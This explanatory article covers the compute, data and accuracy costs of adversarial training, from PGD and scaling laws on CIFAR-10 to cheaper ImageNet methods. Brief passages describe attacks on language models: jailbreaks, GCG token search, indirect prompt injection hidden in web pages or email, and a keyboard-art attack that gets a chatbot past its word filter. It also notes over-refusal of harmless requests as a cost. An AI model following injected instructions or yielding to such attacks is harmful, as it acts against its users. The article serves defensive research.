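# The cost of adversarial training and how to divide defences among types of attack

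## What adversarial training does and where its costs come from

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, the developer repeatedly attacks the model with adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to cause mistakes, and trains it to answer them correctly. The method is one of the few defences that have held up under serious testing. However, a training step can take about nine times the computation of an ordinary one, and the finished model often does somewhat worse on normal inputs.

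The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint pattern to the photograph, which changed how the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled it. The pattern changed each pixel value by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image and is too little for a person to see. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) also includes the picture, and its caption gives the new label as "gibbon".

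Adversarial attacks also work on text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes an attack in which the user draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters. The chatbot censors the word in plain English but gives the harmful information when the word is drawn. Text attacks are older than the panda example, since researchers showed in 2004 that they could get past spam filters. Text attacks are harder to compute than image attacks because a word can't be changed slightly, as a pixel's brightness can, and the altered text still has to mean the same thing.

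Such small changes work on images because there are so many pixels. Suppose a model multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who shifts every value by $\epsilon$, each in the direction that increases the sum, raises it by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. With 150,000 input values, a shift of 0.007 and an average weight size of 0.01, the sum rises by 10.5, although no single value has visibly changed. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave enough like this sum for the same trick to work on them.

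### Threat models and types of attack

A threat model specifies what an attacker knows, wants and can change. A claim that a model is "robust" means little without one. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's answers. Grey-box attacks lie in between. Developers test against white-box attacks to approximate the worst case, but attackers often need only black-box access. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically fool a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries. Real attackers may not use such computational methods at all. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and the attackers had made them with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring.

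The panda is an example of evasion, in which the attacker alters an input to a finished model. In poisoning, the attacker acts earlier, inserting or changing training data or tampering with the model itself so that it later misbehaves, sometimes only when a chosen trigger appears. In model theft, also called model extraction, the attacker sends queries to work out the model's design or parameters. In inversion, or data reconstruction, the attacker uses a model to recover the data it was trained on, such as medical records.

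Language models have brought further types of attack. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its developer trained it to refuse. People write jailbreaks by hand or use automated attacks such as greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which searches for a string of tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) to add to a prompt. Prompt injection hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. It works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from instructions the user types.

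Adversarial training applies most directly to evasion, jailbreaks and prompt injection, because a developer can produce these attacks during training and knows how the model should respond. Poisoning and theft mostly call for other measures, such as checks on training data and limits on queries.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average error small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as the same search with an attacker inside it:

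$$\min_{\theta}\;\underset{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}{\mathbb{E}}\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The pair $(x, y)$ is an input and its correct label, drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of data that the model should handle, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such pairs. The loss $L$ grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the input, chosen from the set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the usual $\mathcal{S}$ lets each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, move up or down by at most 8.

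The formula's inner maximum is the attack, a search for the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the defence, a search for parameters that keep the loss low even under that change. If the worst loss is small enough for every input, no change in $\mathcal{S}$ can fool the model. This guarantee does not cover changes outside $\mathcal{S}$, and it depends on finding the true maximum, which nobody can compute exactly for a large network.

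Replacing the inner search with random noise would take the least computation, but it gave little or no protection when Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their ordinarily trained network misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits. Training with either of two kinds of random noise left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, while adversarial training cut it to 17.9%. The effects of random changes mostly cancel out, so they seldom produce the inputs that would expose the network's weakness.

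The attack in that experiment took a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss, which shows for each pixel whether a higher or lower value would increase the error, and moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

One gradient step is a fair approximation when the allowed change is small. Mądry and colleagues found that when the allowed change is large, a network can learn to handle examples made this way and remain defenceless against a more careful attacker. They therefore trained against projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

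PGD does not always find the worst change either, but there is fairly good evidence that it comes close. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended in different places with very similar losses, and no run did far better than the rest. They conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients is unlikely to improve much on PGD, though they accepted that isolated points with higher loss might exist. Researchers now usually test finished image classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes modified versions of PGD.

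### One training step with ten attack steps

A common recipe for CIFAR-10 uses ten PGD steps, with a step size $\alpha$ of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255 (the same limit of 8 as before, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1). Each attack step follows the rule

$$\delta^{t} = \mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal{S}}\left(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta^{t-1}, y))\right)$$

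The computer takes a batch of labelled images and gives each a small random change, $\delta^0$, within the limit. It runs the changed images through the network, measures the loss, and works backwards to find how each pixel affects the loss. It then moves every pixel by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss. If a pixel is now more than 8/255 from its original value, the computer moves it back to that limit; this is the "projection" in the method's name. Ten steps can move a pixel by up to 20/255, enough to cross the whole permitted range of 16/255.

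The network learns only after the computer has generated the attacked images. The computer then trains it on those images with their original, correct labels, adjusting the parameters to reduce the loss, as in ordinary training. The next batch needs a fresh attack, because the parameters have changed and the old adversarial examples may no longer fool the model. Developers therefore cannot build a stock of adversarial examples once and reuse it without drawbacks.

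This procedure might not lower the worst-case loss, since every change in the parameters can also change which attack is worst. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, a small enough step down the gradient at the exact worst case does lower that loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because neural networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate worst case. Even so, the loss on attacked images fell steadily in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues.

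### The cost of a step

The extra computation is easy to estimate. Let one unit be the cost of a forward pass, in which the network turns an input into an answer. Working backwards to the input costs about one more unit, and computing how to change the weights (the bulk of the parameters) costs about another. An ordinary training step therefore takes 3 units. An attack step takes 2, because the attacker changes the image and leaves the weights alone. Ten attack steps and one training step come to

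$$10 \times 2 + 3 = 23 \text{ units},$$

or about 8 times an ordinary step. In general, $K$ attack steps multiply the cost by $(2K+3)/3$. That is about 1.7 for the one-step attack, 5.7 for the seven steps that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, and 28 for the forty they used on MNIST.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) gives a figure of 9. It also uses ten PGD steps, but trains with TRADES, a loss that compares the model's output on the attacked image with its output on the clean one. Training on both versions of each image adds a clean training pass of 3 units. The attack also needs the network's output on the clean image, which adds 1 unit.

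| Part of the step | Plain PGD training | Bartoldson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ten attack steps | 20 | 20 |
| Clean forward pass for the attack | 0 | 1 |
| Forward passes for training | 1 | 2 |
| Backward passes for training | 2 | 4 |
| Total units | 23 | 27 |
| Multiple of an ordinary step | 7.7 | 9 |

Their count of 27 comes from a software tool that tallies floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual arithmetic operations researchers use to measure compute. They note that a more efficient program could reuse one of the clean forward passes. This would reduce the total to 26 units, still about 9 times the compute of an ordinary step.

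### Four kinds of cost

The multiplier describes one step, and a developer's total compute also depends on the size of the model and the number of steps. Robust models tend to need to be larger. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, some gave the same answer to every image, although they could learn the task under ordinary training. But even with a high multiplier, adversarial training can be a small share of total compute. Language models first go through pretraining, a long stage of learning from large amounts of text. If a later safety stage takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, multiplying its compute by nine raises it to only 9% of the pretraining compute.

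Adversarial training can also require much more data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and earlier researchers added as many as 50 million synthetic ones to improve robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues, whose scaling laws for CIFAR-10 quantify this need for data, later trained their best model on 300 million. The number of training examples can grow while the compute per example stays the same, so neither figure can be calculated from the other.

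Adversarial training can also lower accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated attack. The large CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Its robust accuracy after adversarial training was 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD. The attack success rate, which counts only inputs the model got right before the attack, was about 48%, because the attack spoiled 41.5 of every 87.3 correct answers. Clean accuracy does not fall on every task. When Goodfellow and colleagues used the weaker one-step attack for training on MNIST, the error on clean digits fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%. In chat models, the corresponding loss is in usefulness, often because the model refuses harmless requests (over-refusal).

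The fourth cost comes from having to repeat the training. Vassilev and colleagues recount how one pair of researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and another team broke thirteen published defences. Adversarial training has a better record than most defences, but it prepares a model for the attacks used in training. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) points out that a defence fitted to one type of change offers no guarantee against others and sometimes makes a model more vulnerable to them. A new type of attack can therefore require another round of training, which uses more compute and again risks reducing accuracy.

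### Expected loss and the question of allocation

Developers rarely have the budget to prepare for every attack at once. If a developer ran a separate ten-step attack for each of three types of change and trained on the worst result, each training step would take about 63 units, or 21 times as many as an ordinary one. Tramèr and Boneh described scaling efficiently to several types as an open problem. Expected loss is a natural starting point for choosing which attacks to prepare for. It is the probability of an attack times the damage if it succeeds, summed over attacks. Vassilev and colleagues define risk similarly, by the extent of a threat and the severity of the outcome.

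Suppose a company faces two attacks, and take each probability as the yearly chance that the attack occurs and succeeds:

- Attack A: 0.20 × 100,000 dollars = 20,000 dollars a year
- Attack B: 0.01 × 5,000,000 dollars = 50,000 dollars a year

The total expected loss is 70,000 dollars a year. Attack A is twenty times as likely, but attack B accounts for most of the loss. If the company can afford to train against only one of them, and training would halve either attack's chance of success, choosing A saves 10,000 dollars a year and choosing B saves 25,000. But if training cuts B's chance of success by only a tenth, choosing B saves just 5,000 dollars, and A is the better choice. So the company needs to know how much each defence achieves for its price, as well as how likely and how harmful each attack is.

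The min-max objective doesn't account for how likely an attack is. It covers every change in $\mathcal{S}$, even those no attacker would try, and ignores common attacks outside $\mathcal{S}$. A developer can widen $\mathcal{S}$ and still optimize for the worst case, or weight each type of attack by its likelihood. These approaches can produce different models.

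## Small image classifiers: the data and compute needed for robustness

Researchers have studied the data and compute needed for robustness most closely on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, where attacks can usually change each colour value by at most 8/255. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests image classifiers with AutoAttack, the network of Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. The best published result is now about 75%, while the best ordinary classifiers get nearly every unaltered image right. Better training methods account for part of the rise, but more of it came from training bigger networks on far more images.

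### Why robust accuracy takes more examples

Adversarial training protects a network much better on its training images than on new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues described a CIFAR-10 network that withstood attacks on nearly all of its training images but only about half of the test images. Ordinary training on the same 50,000 photographs leaves a gap of only a few percentage points between training and test accuracy. To find out whether a shortage of data could explain the larger gap, they studied a learning problem simple enough to solve by hand.

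The problem has two classes, with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each input consists of $d$ numbers:

$$x = y\theta + \sigma z$$

Here $\theta$ is the centre of one class and $-\theta$ the centre of the other, $z$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, and $\sigma$ scales the noise. The learner isn't given $\theta$. It multiplies each training example by its label, averages the results to get the weights $w$, and classifies a new input by the sign of the weighted sum $w \cdot x$.

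Suppose $d$ is 10,000, every entry of $\theta$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and $\sigma$ is 5. A learner with a single example gets weights with noise five times as large as the signal. The resulting classifier still misclassifies fewer than one new input in 10,000, because the signal adds up to about 10,000 across the 10,000 coordinates, while the noise mostly cancels out and has a standard deviation of about 2,550.

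An attacker who can shift every number in the input by 0.25, each in the direction that hurts most, lowers the sum by 0.25 times the total size of the weights. That is about 10,170, which cancels the whole signal. The errors in the weights point in random directions, so they did little harm before, but the attacker makes all of them count against the classifier. Accuracy falls to roughly 50%. If the learner averages four examples instead of one, the noise in the weights halves and the attack removes only about 5,400. That leaves a signal of 4,600 against noise of about 1,350, and the error rate under attack drops below one in a thousand.

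Schmidt and colleagues proved the general result that one example is enough for ordinary accuracy as long as $\sigma$ is at most a small multiple of $d^{1/4}$. They also proved that, at that noise level, robust accuracy against shifts of size $\epsilon$ needs a number of examples proportional to $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$, and that no learning method can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. In the example above, if $d$ were raised to 1,000,000 and the noise raised to match, one example would still be enough for ordinary accuracy, but the learner would need about 40 examples instead of four for the same protection.

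The square root applies to two clouds of random numbers, so it does not predict how much extra data is needed for the photographs in CIFAR-10, which have 3,072 colour values each. Schmidt and colleagues also found a case where robustness needs no extra data. If every number in the input is either $+1$ or $-1$, a classifier can round the altered values back to the originals, and one example is enough again. MNIST digits are almost purely black and white, which helps explain why networks became robust on them without extra data.

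### Unlabelled and generated images

Large datasets are expensive because people have to label the training images. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, showed that most of the extra examples don't need human labels. This works in the two-class problem because a classifier built from one labelled example is almost always right on unaltered inputs. The learner can use it to label many more examples and then average those.

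They did the same with photographs. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, used it to label 500,000 similar pictures from a large web collection, and ran adversarial training on both sets together. The resulting network has 59.53% robust accuracy on RobustBench. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) provides a cleaner comparison. Gowal, Qin and colleagues trained the same large network with and without additional photographs, and it reached 57.14% on CIFAR-10 alone and 65.87% with the extra data. The 57.14% result is 13 points above that of Mądry and colleagues, so better methods and larger networks had helped a good deal even without extra data.

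Suitable photographs are in limited supply, so researchers next turned to generated images. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) trained a diffusion model on only the CIFAR-10 training set and used it to generate 100 million more images. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images and can then produce new ones from pure noise. With the generated images, a network of 267 million parameters reached 66.10% robust accuracy, slightly above the result with real extra photographs, although its clean accuracy was lower (88.74% against 91.10%). Smaller networks gained less from the same images. One with 36 million parameters reached 63.38%, and a still smaller one 58.50%.

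A generator trained on the same 50,000 photographs can help even though it adds no new photographs, probably because its images make memorization harder. During long adversarial training on a small dataset, robust accuracy on test images starts to fall while the loss on training images keeps improving, a problem known as robust overfitting. A network can't memorize its training images as easily when few of them are repeated.

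Better generators then gave better results with fewer images. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used a newer diffusion model and reached 70.69% with 50 million images, half as many as Gowal and colleagues had used for a network of the same size. The usual measure of a generator's quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower is better, and 0 means the statistics match.

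In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues varied the share of generated images in the training data while holding the amount of training fixed. They used a vision transformer, an image classifier with the type of architecture common in language models. Trained on real photographs alone, it reached 56.9% robust accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack and only 77.2% clean accuracy. With 10% generated images, these rose to 62.6% and 88.9%. The best robust accuracy, 73.8%, came with 90% generated images, and training on generated images alone gave 73.6%.

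Researchers disagree about how much image quality matters. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) suggest that it may not be the main reason generated images help, and point to earlier evidence that such images are easier to classify than real ones. They also trained the classifier to form internal representations similar to the diffusion model's. This added 2.4 points of robust accuracy with no generated images, 0.7 points with 1 million and about half a point with 20 million, so the technique partly substitutes for extra data.

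The table shows the main results in order. The figures for Wu and colleagues are their own, and the others are from RobustBench.

| Work | Extra images | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | None | 46 million | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 real | 36 million | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues | 100 million generated | 267 million | 88.74% | 66.10% |
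| Wang and colleagues | 50 million generated | 267 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million generated | 366 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues | 50 million generated | 302 million | 95.76% | 74.97% |

### A formula for model size, data and image quality

By 2023, the record had come from a large network trained on a great many images, but nobody knew whether the balance between network size and number of images was right. Bartoldson and colleagues studied this balance with scaling laws, formulas fitted to many training runs that predict how well a larger run would do. They trained eight networks of the WideResNet type, the standard architecture for this problem, with between 6 million and 316 million parameters. Each run used between 5 million and 100 million images from one of seven generators, whose FID ranged from 35.54 down to 1.65. The networks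 saw almost every image only once. The whole project took 238 training runs and more than $10^{22}$ FLOPs.

Their main formula, with the fitted numbers filled in, is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images and $F$ the FID of the generator. $L$ is the TRADES loss on test images, which combines performance on clean and attacked versions. The term with $N$ is the loss due to the network's limited size, and the term with $D$ is the loss due to limited data. The last term is a floor that remains however large the network and the dataset become. Poor images raise this floor, and they also reduce how much there is to gain from adding more of them. A separate fit converts the loss into robust accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack, which tends to be about one point higher than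 accuracy under AutoAttack:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \approx 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

The formula matched runs on two generators that the team had left out of the fitting. It was inaccurate for the worst images (FID 35.54), which needed a more complicated version that accounts for overfitting.

To turn sizes into costs, Bartoldson and colleagues use the approximation

$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 7822\,N D$$

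For ordinary training of language models, the usual figure is 6 instead of 7,822, with $D$ counted in tokens. Adversarial training accounts for a factor of nine, and most of the remaining difference comes from the architecture. A WideResNet applies the same weights at many positions in the image and shrinks the image between its three stages, so it uses each weight about 145 times per image on average. Each use takes one multiplication and one addition, and a training step takes as much compute as 27 forward passes, which gives $27 \times 2 \times 145 = 7{,}830$.

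These two formulas can be used to find the best way to divide a given amount of compute between parameters and images. The best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.48, and the best number of images as compute to the power 0.52. With 100 times the compute, it is therefore best to use $100^{0.48} \approx 9$ times the parameters and $100^{0.52} \approx 11$ times the images. Earlier researchers found a similar, nearly equal split for language models. However, the split is only this even when the generated images are good. With the worst generator, a simpler method of estimation gave exponents of 0.73 for parameters and 0.27 for images, because adding more bad images helps little.

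The 2023 record holder, by Wang and colleagues, was far from this balance. It had 267 million parameters and was trained on 100 million images, counting repeats, which took about $2.1 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs. With the same compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with only 79 million parameters on roughly 340 million images. It reached 71.59% robust accuracy, about a point more than the larger network, and takes less than a third as much compute to run.

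If a developer uses 100 times as much compute, the network grows to about 720 million parameters and the dataset to about 3.7 billion images. With images of the best available quality (an FID of 1.65), robust accuracy rises from about 71% to about 76% under the fitted formula. Doubling only the data, from 50 million to 100 million images, adds about 1.4 percentage points.

The best network in the study had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, 300 million of them distinct, with one real photograph for every seven generated ones. It reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. Attacks succeeded about 21% of the time, compared with 49% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. *VanillaBench* (2026) found that robust CIFAR-10 models still score 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points lower on clean images than ordinary models of the same architecture. Training the 366-million-parameter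 network took about $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs. The same approximation gives about $4 \times 10^{22}$ for LLaMA-7B, an early open language model from Meta, so a classifier that sorts tiny pictures into ten classes used about a twenty-eighth as much compute as a general-purpose language model.

A developer who expects to run the model many times can choose a network smaller than the optimum. According to the scaling law, a network half the optimal size, trained on more images to compensate, needs only about 10% more training compute.

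### The predicted ceiling and the human study

With perfect images and no limit on the size of the network or dataset, only the floor of 0.48 remains in the formula, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. By the same calculation, images from real generators lower this maximum to about 84% at an FID of 1.65 and about 76% at 6.79. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ FLOPs even with unlimited perfect images. That is some 700 million times the compute used for their best network, and would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time 3,000 years.

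This estimate calls for caution because the largest run used for fitting took about $2.5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs, and $10^{30}$ is more than nine orders of magnitude beyond that. Whether there is a ceiling also depends partly on the formula. The team tried three, and for one of the better generators they report the loss each predicts at $10^{25}$ FLOPs. Converted to robust accuracy, the two formulas with a floor on the loss give about 79% and 80%, while a simple power law without one gives 88%. All three fit the existing runs reasonably well and imply that the 2023 record holder was too large for its compute budget, but their predictions differ at far larger budgets.

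Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues had asked a similar question in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a smaller study that shares an author with Bartoldson's. They found that additional compute improves adversarial training less than ordinary training. They also had trouble reproducing some of the leading methods, whose results changed with small differences in the training setup. Their scaling laws did not include image quality. Bartoldson and colleagues are more optimistic in one respect, since they showed that dividing the same compute better between parameters and images could raise accuracy, but neither team expects compute alone to solve the problem.

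If the floor is real, there should be a reason why some attacked images are impossible to classify. Bartoldson and colleagues looked for one in the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team classified the attacked images, marking each answer as high or low confidence, and later did the same for the clean versions. GPT-4 also classified the attacked images. The three people averaged about 64% accuracy on the attacked images, and each did at least 21% worse than on the clean versions.

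The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four people got it right or one did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object. In 39% of the invalid ones, the attack had created a convincing picture of something else, so the network and most of the people made the same mistake. For example, a horse could end up looking like a dog. The correct label in the benchmark is still "horse", and any other answer counts as a failure.

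Assuming that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images that the network got right, the average person would score 90.46% on the full test set. This is strikingly close to the predicted ceiling, but the study is weak evidence because it had only three participants, all from the team that made the prediction. The attacks were also designed to fool the network, so the score doesn't measure how well people would do against attacks designed to fool them. The 90% figure may not be a fixed property of CIFAR-10 either. Earlier research found that images made to fool a robust network fool people more often than images made to fool an ordinary one, so attacks on a still more robust network might produce more invalid images.

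It is safer to conclude that the benchmark understates how well these networks do. Without the invalid images, the best network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises from 90.46% to 96.46%. Invalid images may also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the weaker ten-step attack used in training can produce them too. When it does, the developer uses compute to teach the network a label that no longer fits the image.

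### Results since 2024

Wu and colleagues have the highest result in the table, 74.97% (one of their own tables has 74.94%). They trained repeatedly on only 50 million generated images, which were of slightly lower quality than Bartoldson's. Their network reached 72.17% after 2,000 epochs of about 50,000 images each, and extending training to 10,000 epochs added nearly three points. The longer run used about 500 million images counting repeats, the same as for Bartoldson's best network. At the speed they report, it would take about 43 hours on a TPU v4-256, a large cluster of Google's AI chips. Bartoldson's formula gives about 73% for a WideResNet of the same size with the same amount of training, so the choice of architecture seems to add a few points, and the formula's constants would differ for other types of network.

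In April 2026, RobustBench did not include this result and still ranked Bartoldson and colleagues' network first. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also lists that network first, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (October 2026), a survey, still describes 74% as the state of the art. Small differences among the top scores mean little in any case. The second entry on RobustBench adds a filtering step to Bartoldson's network and scored 75.28% under AutoAttack. When researchers adapted the attack to the filter, the score fell to 73.10%, below the unmodified network's.

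Researchers have found that certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof that no allowed change can alter the answer, also need more data. Certified robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model gets right and for which such a proof exists. The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* cites a measurement by Prach and Lampert in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified robust accuracy. Four such gains require 16 times the data, and the survey concludes that adding data probably can't continue indefinitely. *LipNeXt* (2026), which scales certified models up to a billion parameters, reports that when the network grew but the dataset didn't, clean accuracy kept rising while certified accuracy fell. The researchers added generated images to correct this.

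### Other datasets and attacks

Progress on CIFAR-10, a small and unusually well-studied problem, has not carried over fully to harder ones. On CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size but 100 classes, the best network on RobustBench has 42.66% robust accuracy and 75.22% clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained it with 50 million generated images, as they did their CIFAR-10 network. Wu and colleagues report 44.07% robust accuracy. CIFAR-100 has as many training photographs as CIFAR-10 but only a tenth as many per class, which probably makes it harder both to classify the images and to generate new ones.

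Generated images also help on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million larger photographs for which the usual limit is 4/255. Huang and colleagues added 4 million generated images and raised the robust accuracy of one network from 49.4% to 54.3% and that of another from 51.6% to 54.9%. Both networks had trained on a large image collection before adversarial training began. These results don't show that Bartoldson's exponents hold on ImageNet, and Bartoldson and colleagues call for tests of the near-equal split on other datasets and on vision transformers.

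The type of attack also matters. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared image models of many sizes and found that the attack success rate fell by about 13 percentage points with every tenfold increase in parameters, largely regardless of training method. The rate was close to 50% for small models and below 15% for the largest. However, the attacks were random noise, masks laid over the picture and common image corruptions. None searches for a model's weak points as PGD does, so the result is not evidence that a large model can do without adversarial training against gradient-based attacks.

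## Large image classifiers: attempts to make adversarial training cheaper

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers usually resize them to 224 by 224 pixels. That is 26 times as many images as CIFAR-10, each with 49 times as many pixels, so one pass through the dataset covers about 1,250 times as many pixels. If ordinary training takes two days on a workstation with four graphics processors (GPUs), adding ten attack steps per image makes it take more than two weeks. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that early teams training ImageNet models used 53 GPUs for 10-step attacks and 128 for 30-step attacks. Since then, researchers have tried to reduce the computation by using faster attacks, attacking fewer images and training on smaller images.

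### Reusing gradients

Standard adversarial training runs one backward pass through the network for every attack step and another to update the weights. In "free" adversarial training, Shafahi and colleagues use a single backward pass on each batch of altered images to update the weights and the alterations together.

A single update gives only a weak attack, so the method repeats each batch $m$ times in a row, strengthening the attack each time, and goes through the dataset only $1/m$ as often. Each repetition takes about 3 units of compute, the same as an ordinary training step, so the total compute hardly changes.

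With each batch repeated four times ($m=4$) and perturbations limited to 2/255, a ResNet-50, a standard mid-sized network, reached 43.4% accuracy against 100-step PGD after less than 50 hours of training on four GPUs. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 scored 0.04%. Clean accuracy fell from 76.0% to 64.4%. Repeating each batch eight times lowered accuracy to 40.0% against PGD and 58.1% on clean images.

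Shafahi and colleagues also compared free training with two-step PGD training at the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255. Free training took 3,016 minutes, compared with 10,435 for PGD training, but its robust accuracy was 31.8% rather than 36.3%, and its clean accuracy was about four points lower. Using free training on a larger network, ResNet-152, nearly closed the gap in robust accuracy, but took 2.4 times as long as on ResNet-50, which reduces the saving in training time from 71% to about 30%.

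### One attack step from a random start

*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) returned to the one-step attack, which needs only 5 units per training step but had proved too weak for Mądry and colleagues when the allowed change was large. Wong and colleagues found that the attack's starting point greatly affected the trained network's robustness. On CIFAR-10, training with attacks that started from the unaltered image gave 0% accuracy against 50-step PGD. Starting each attack from a random change within the limit raised accuracy to 44.0%, and a slightly longer step raised it to 46.1%.

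They then trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with this "fast" method and reran free training on the same four GPUs. They measured robust accuracy against 50-step PGD with ten random restarts.

| Method | Limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2/255 | 60.90% | 43.43% | 12.1 |
| Free | 2/255 | 64.37% | 43.28% | 52.2 |
| Fast | 4/255 | 55.45% | 30.18% | 12.1 |
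| Free | 4/255 | 60.42% | 31.08% | 52.2 |

Much of the speedup came from general training techniques. Wong and colleagues used lower-precision arithmetic, which would have cut the time for free training to 38.8 hours, and a learning-rate schedule that needs fewer passes through the data. They also trained on small images first and larger ones later. If all 15 passes had run at the speed of the last phase, training would have taken about 24 hours instead of 12.

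The same techniques speed up multi-step training. With them, seven-step PGD training on CIFAR-10 reached 45% robust accuracy in 17.5 minutes, compared with 6.3 minutes for fast training. Mądry and colleagues' original program, with a larger network, took about 83 hours on the same hardware. The single-step attack therefore accounts for less than a factor of three of the speedup. Given 69 minutes, seven-step training reached 50.7%, well above the best result for fast training.

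### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can fail suddenly. The network still resists the one-step attack but loses nearly all its resistance to multi-step attacks, often within one pass through the data. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. It occurred when they left out the random start, and when they kept it but made the attack step twice as long as the limit.

A one-step attack from the unaltered image always moves pixels by the full limit, so the network can lower its training loss by learning the right answers for those few altered images, without becoming robust to smaller changes. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) took a network that had failed in this way and attacked it with one-step changes of different sizes. Its accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255.

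The training attack also stops working. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes images whose loss is lower after the attack than before it. A few appear before the collapse. Once there are many, the developer is still using the compute needed for adversarial training but mostly training on harmless images.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) tracked the collapse on CIFAR-10. Accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% between one pass through the data and the next. Copies of the network saved every 25 batches showed that the drop took about 75 batches. In another run, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% over 100 batches while robust accuracy fell from 44% to 11%. Moving gradually from a robust average of earlier weights to the collapsed weights changed the training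 loss by no more than 7.5%, so training did little to push the network back.

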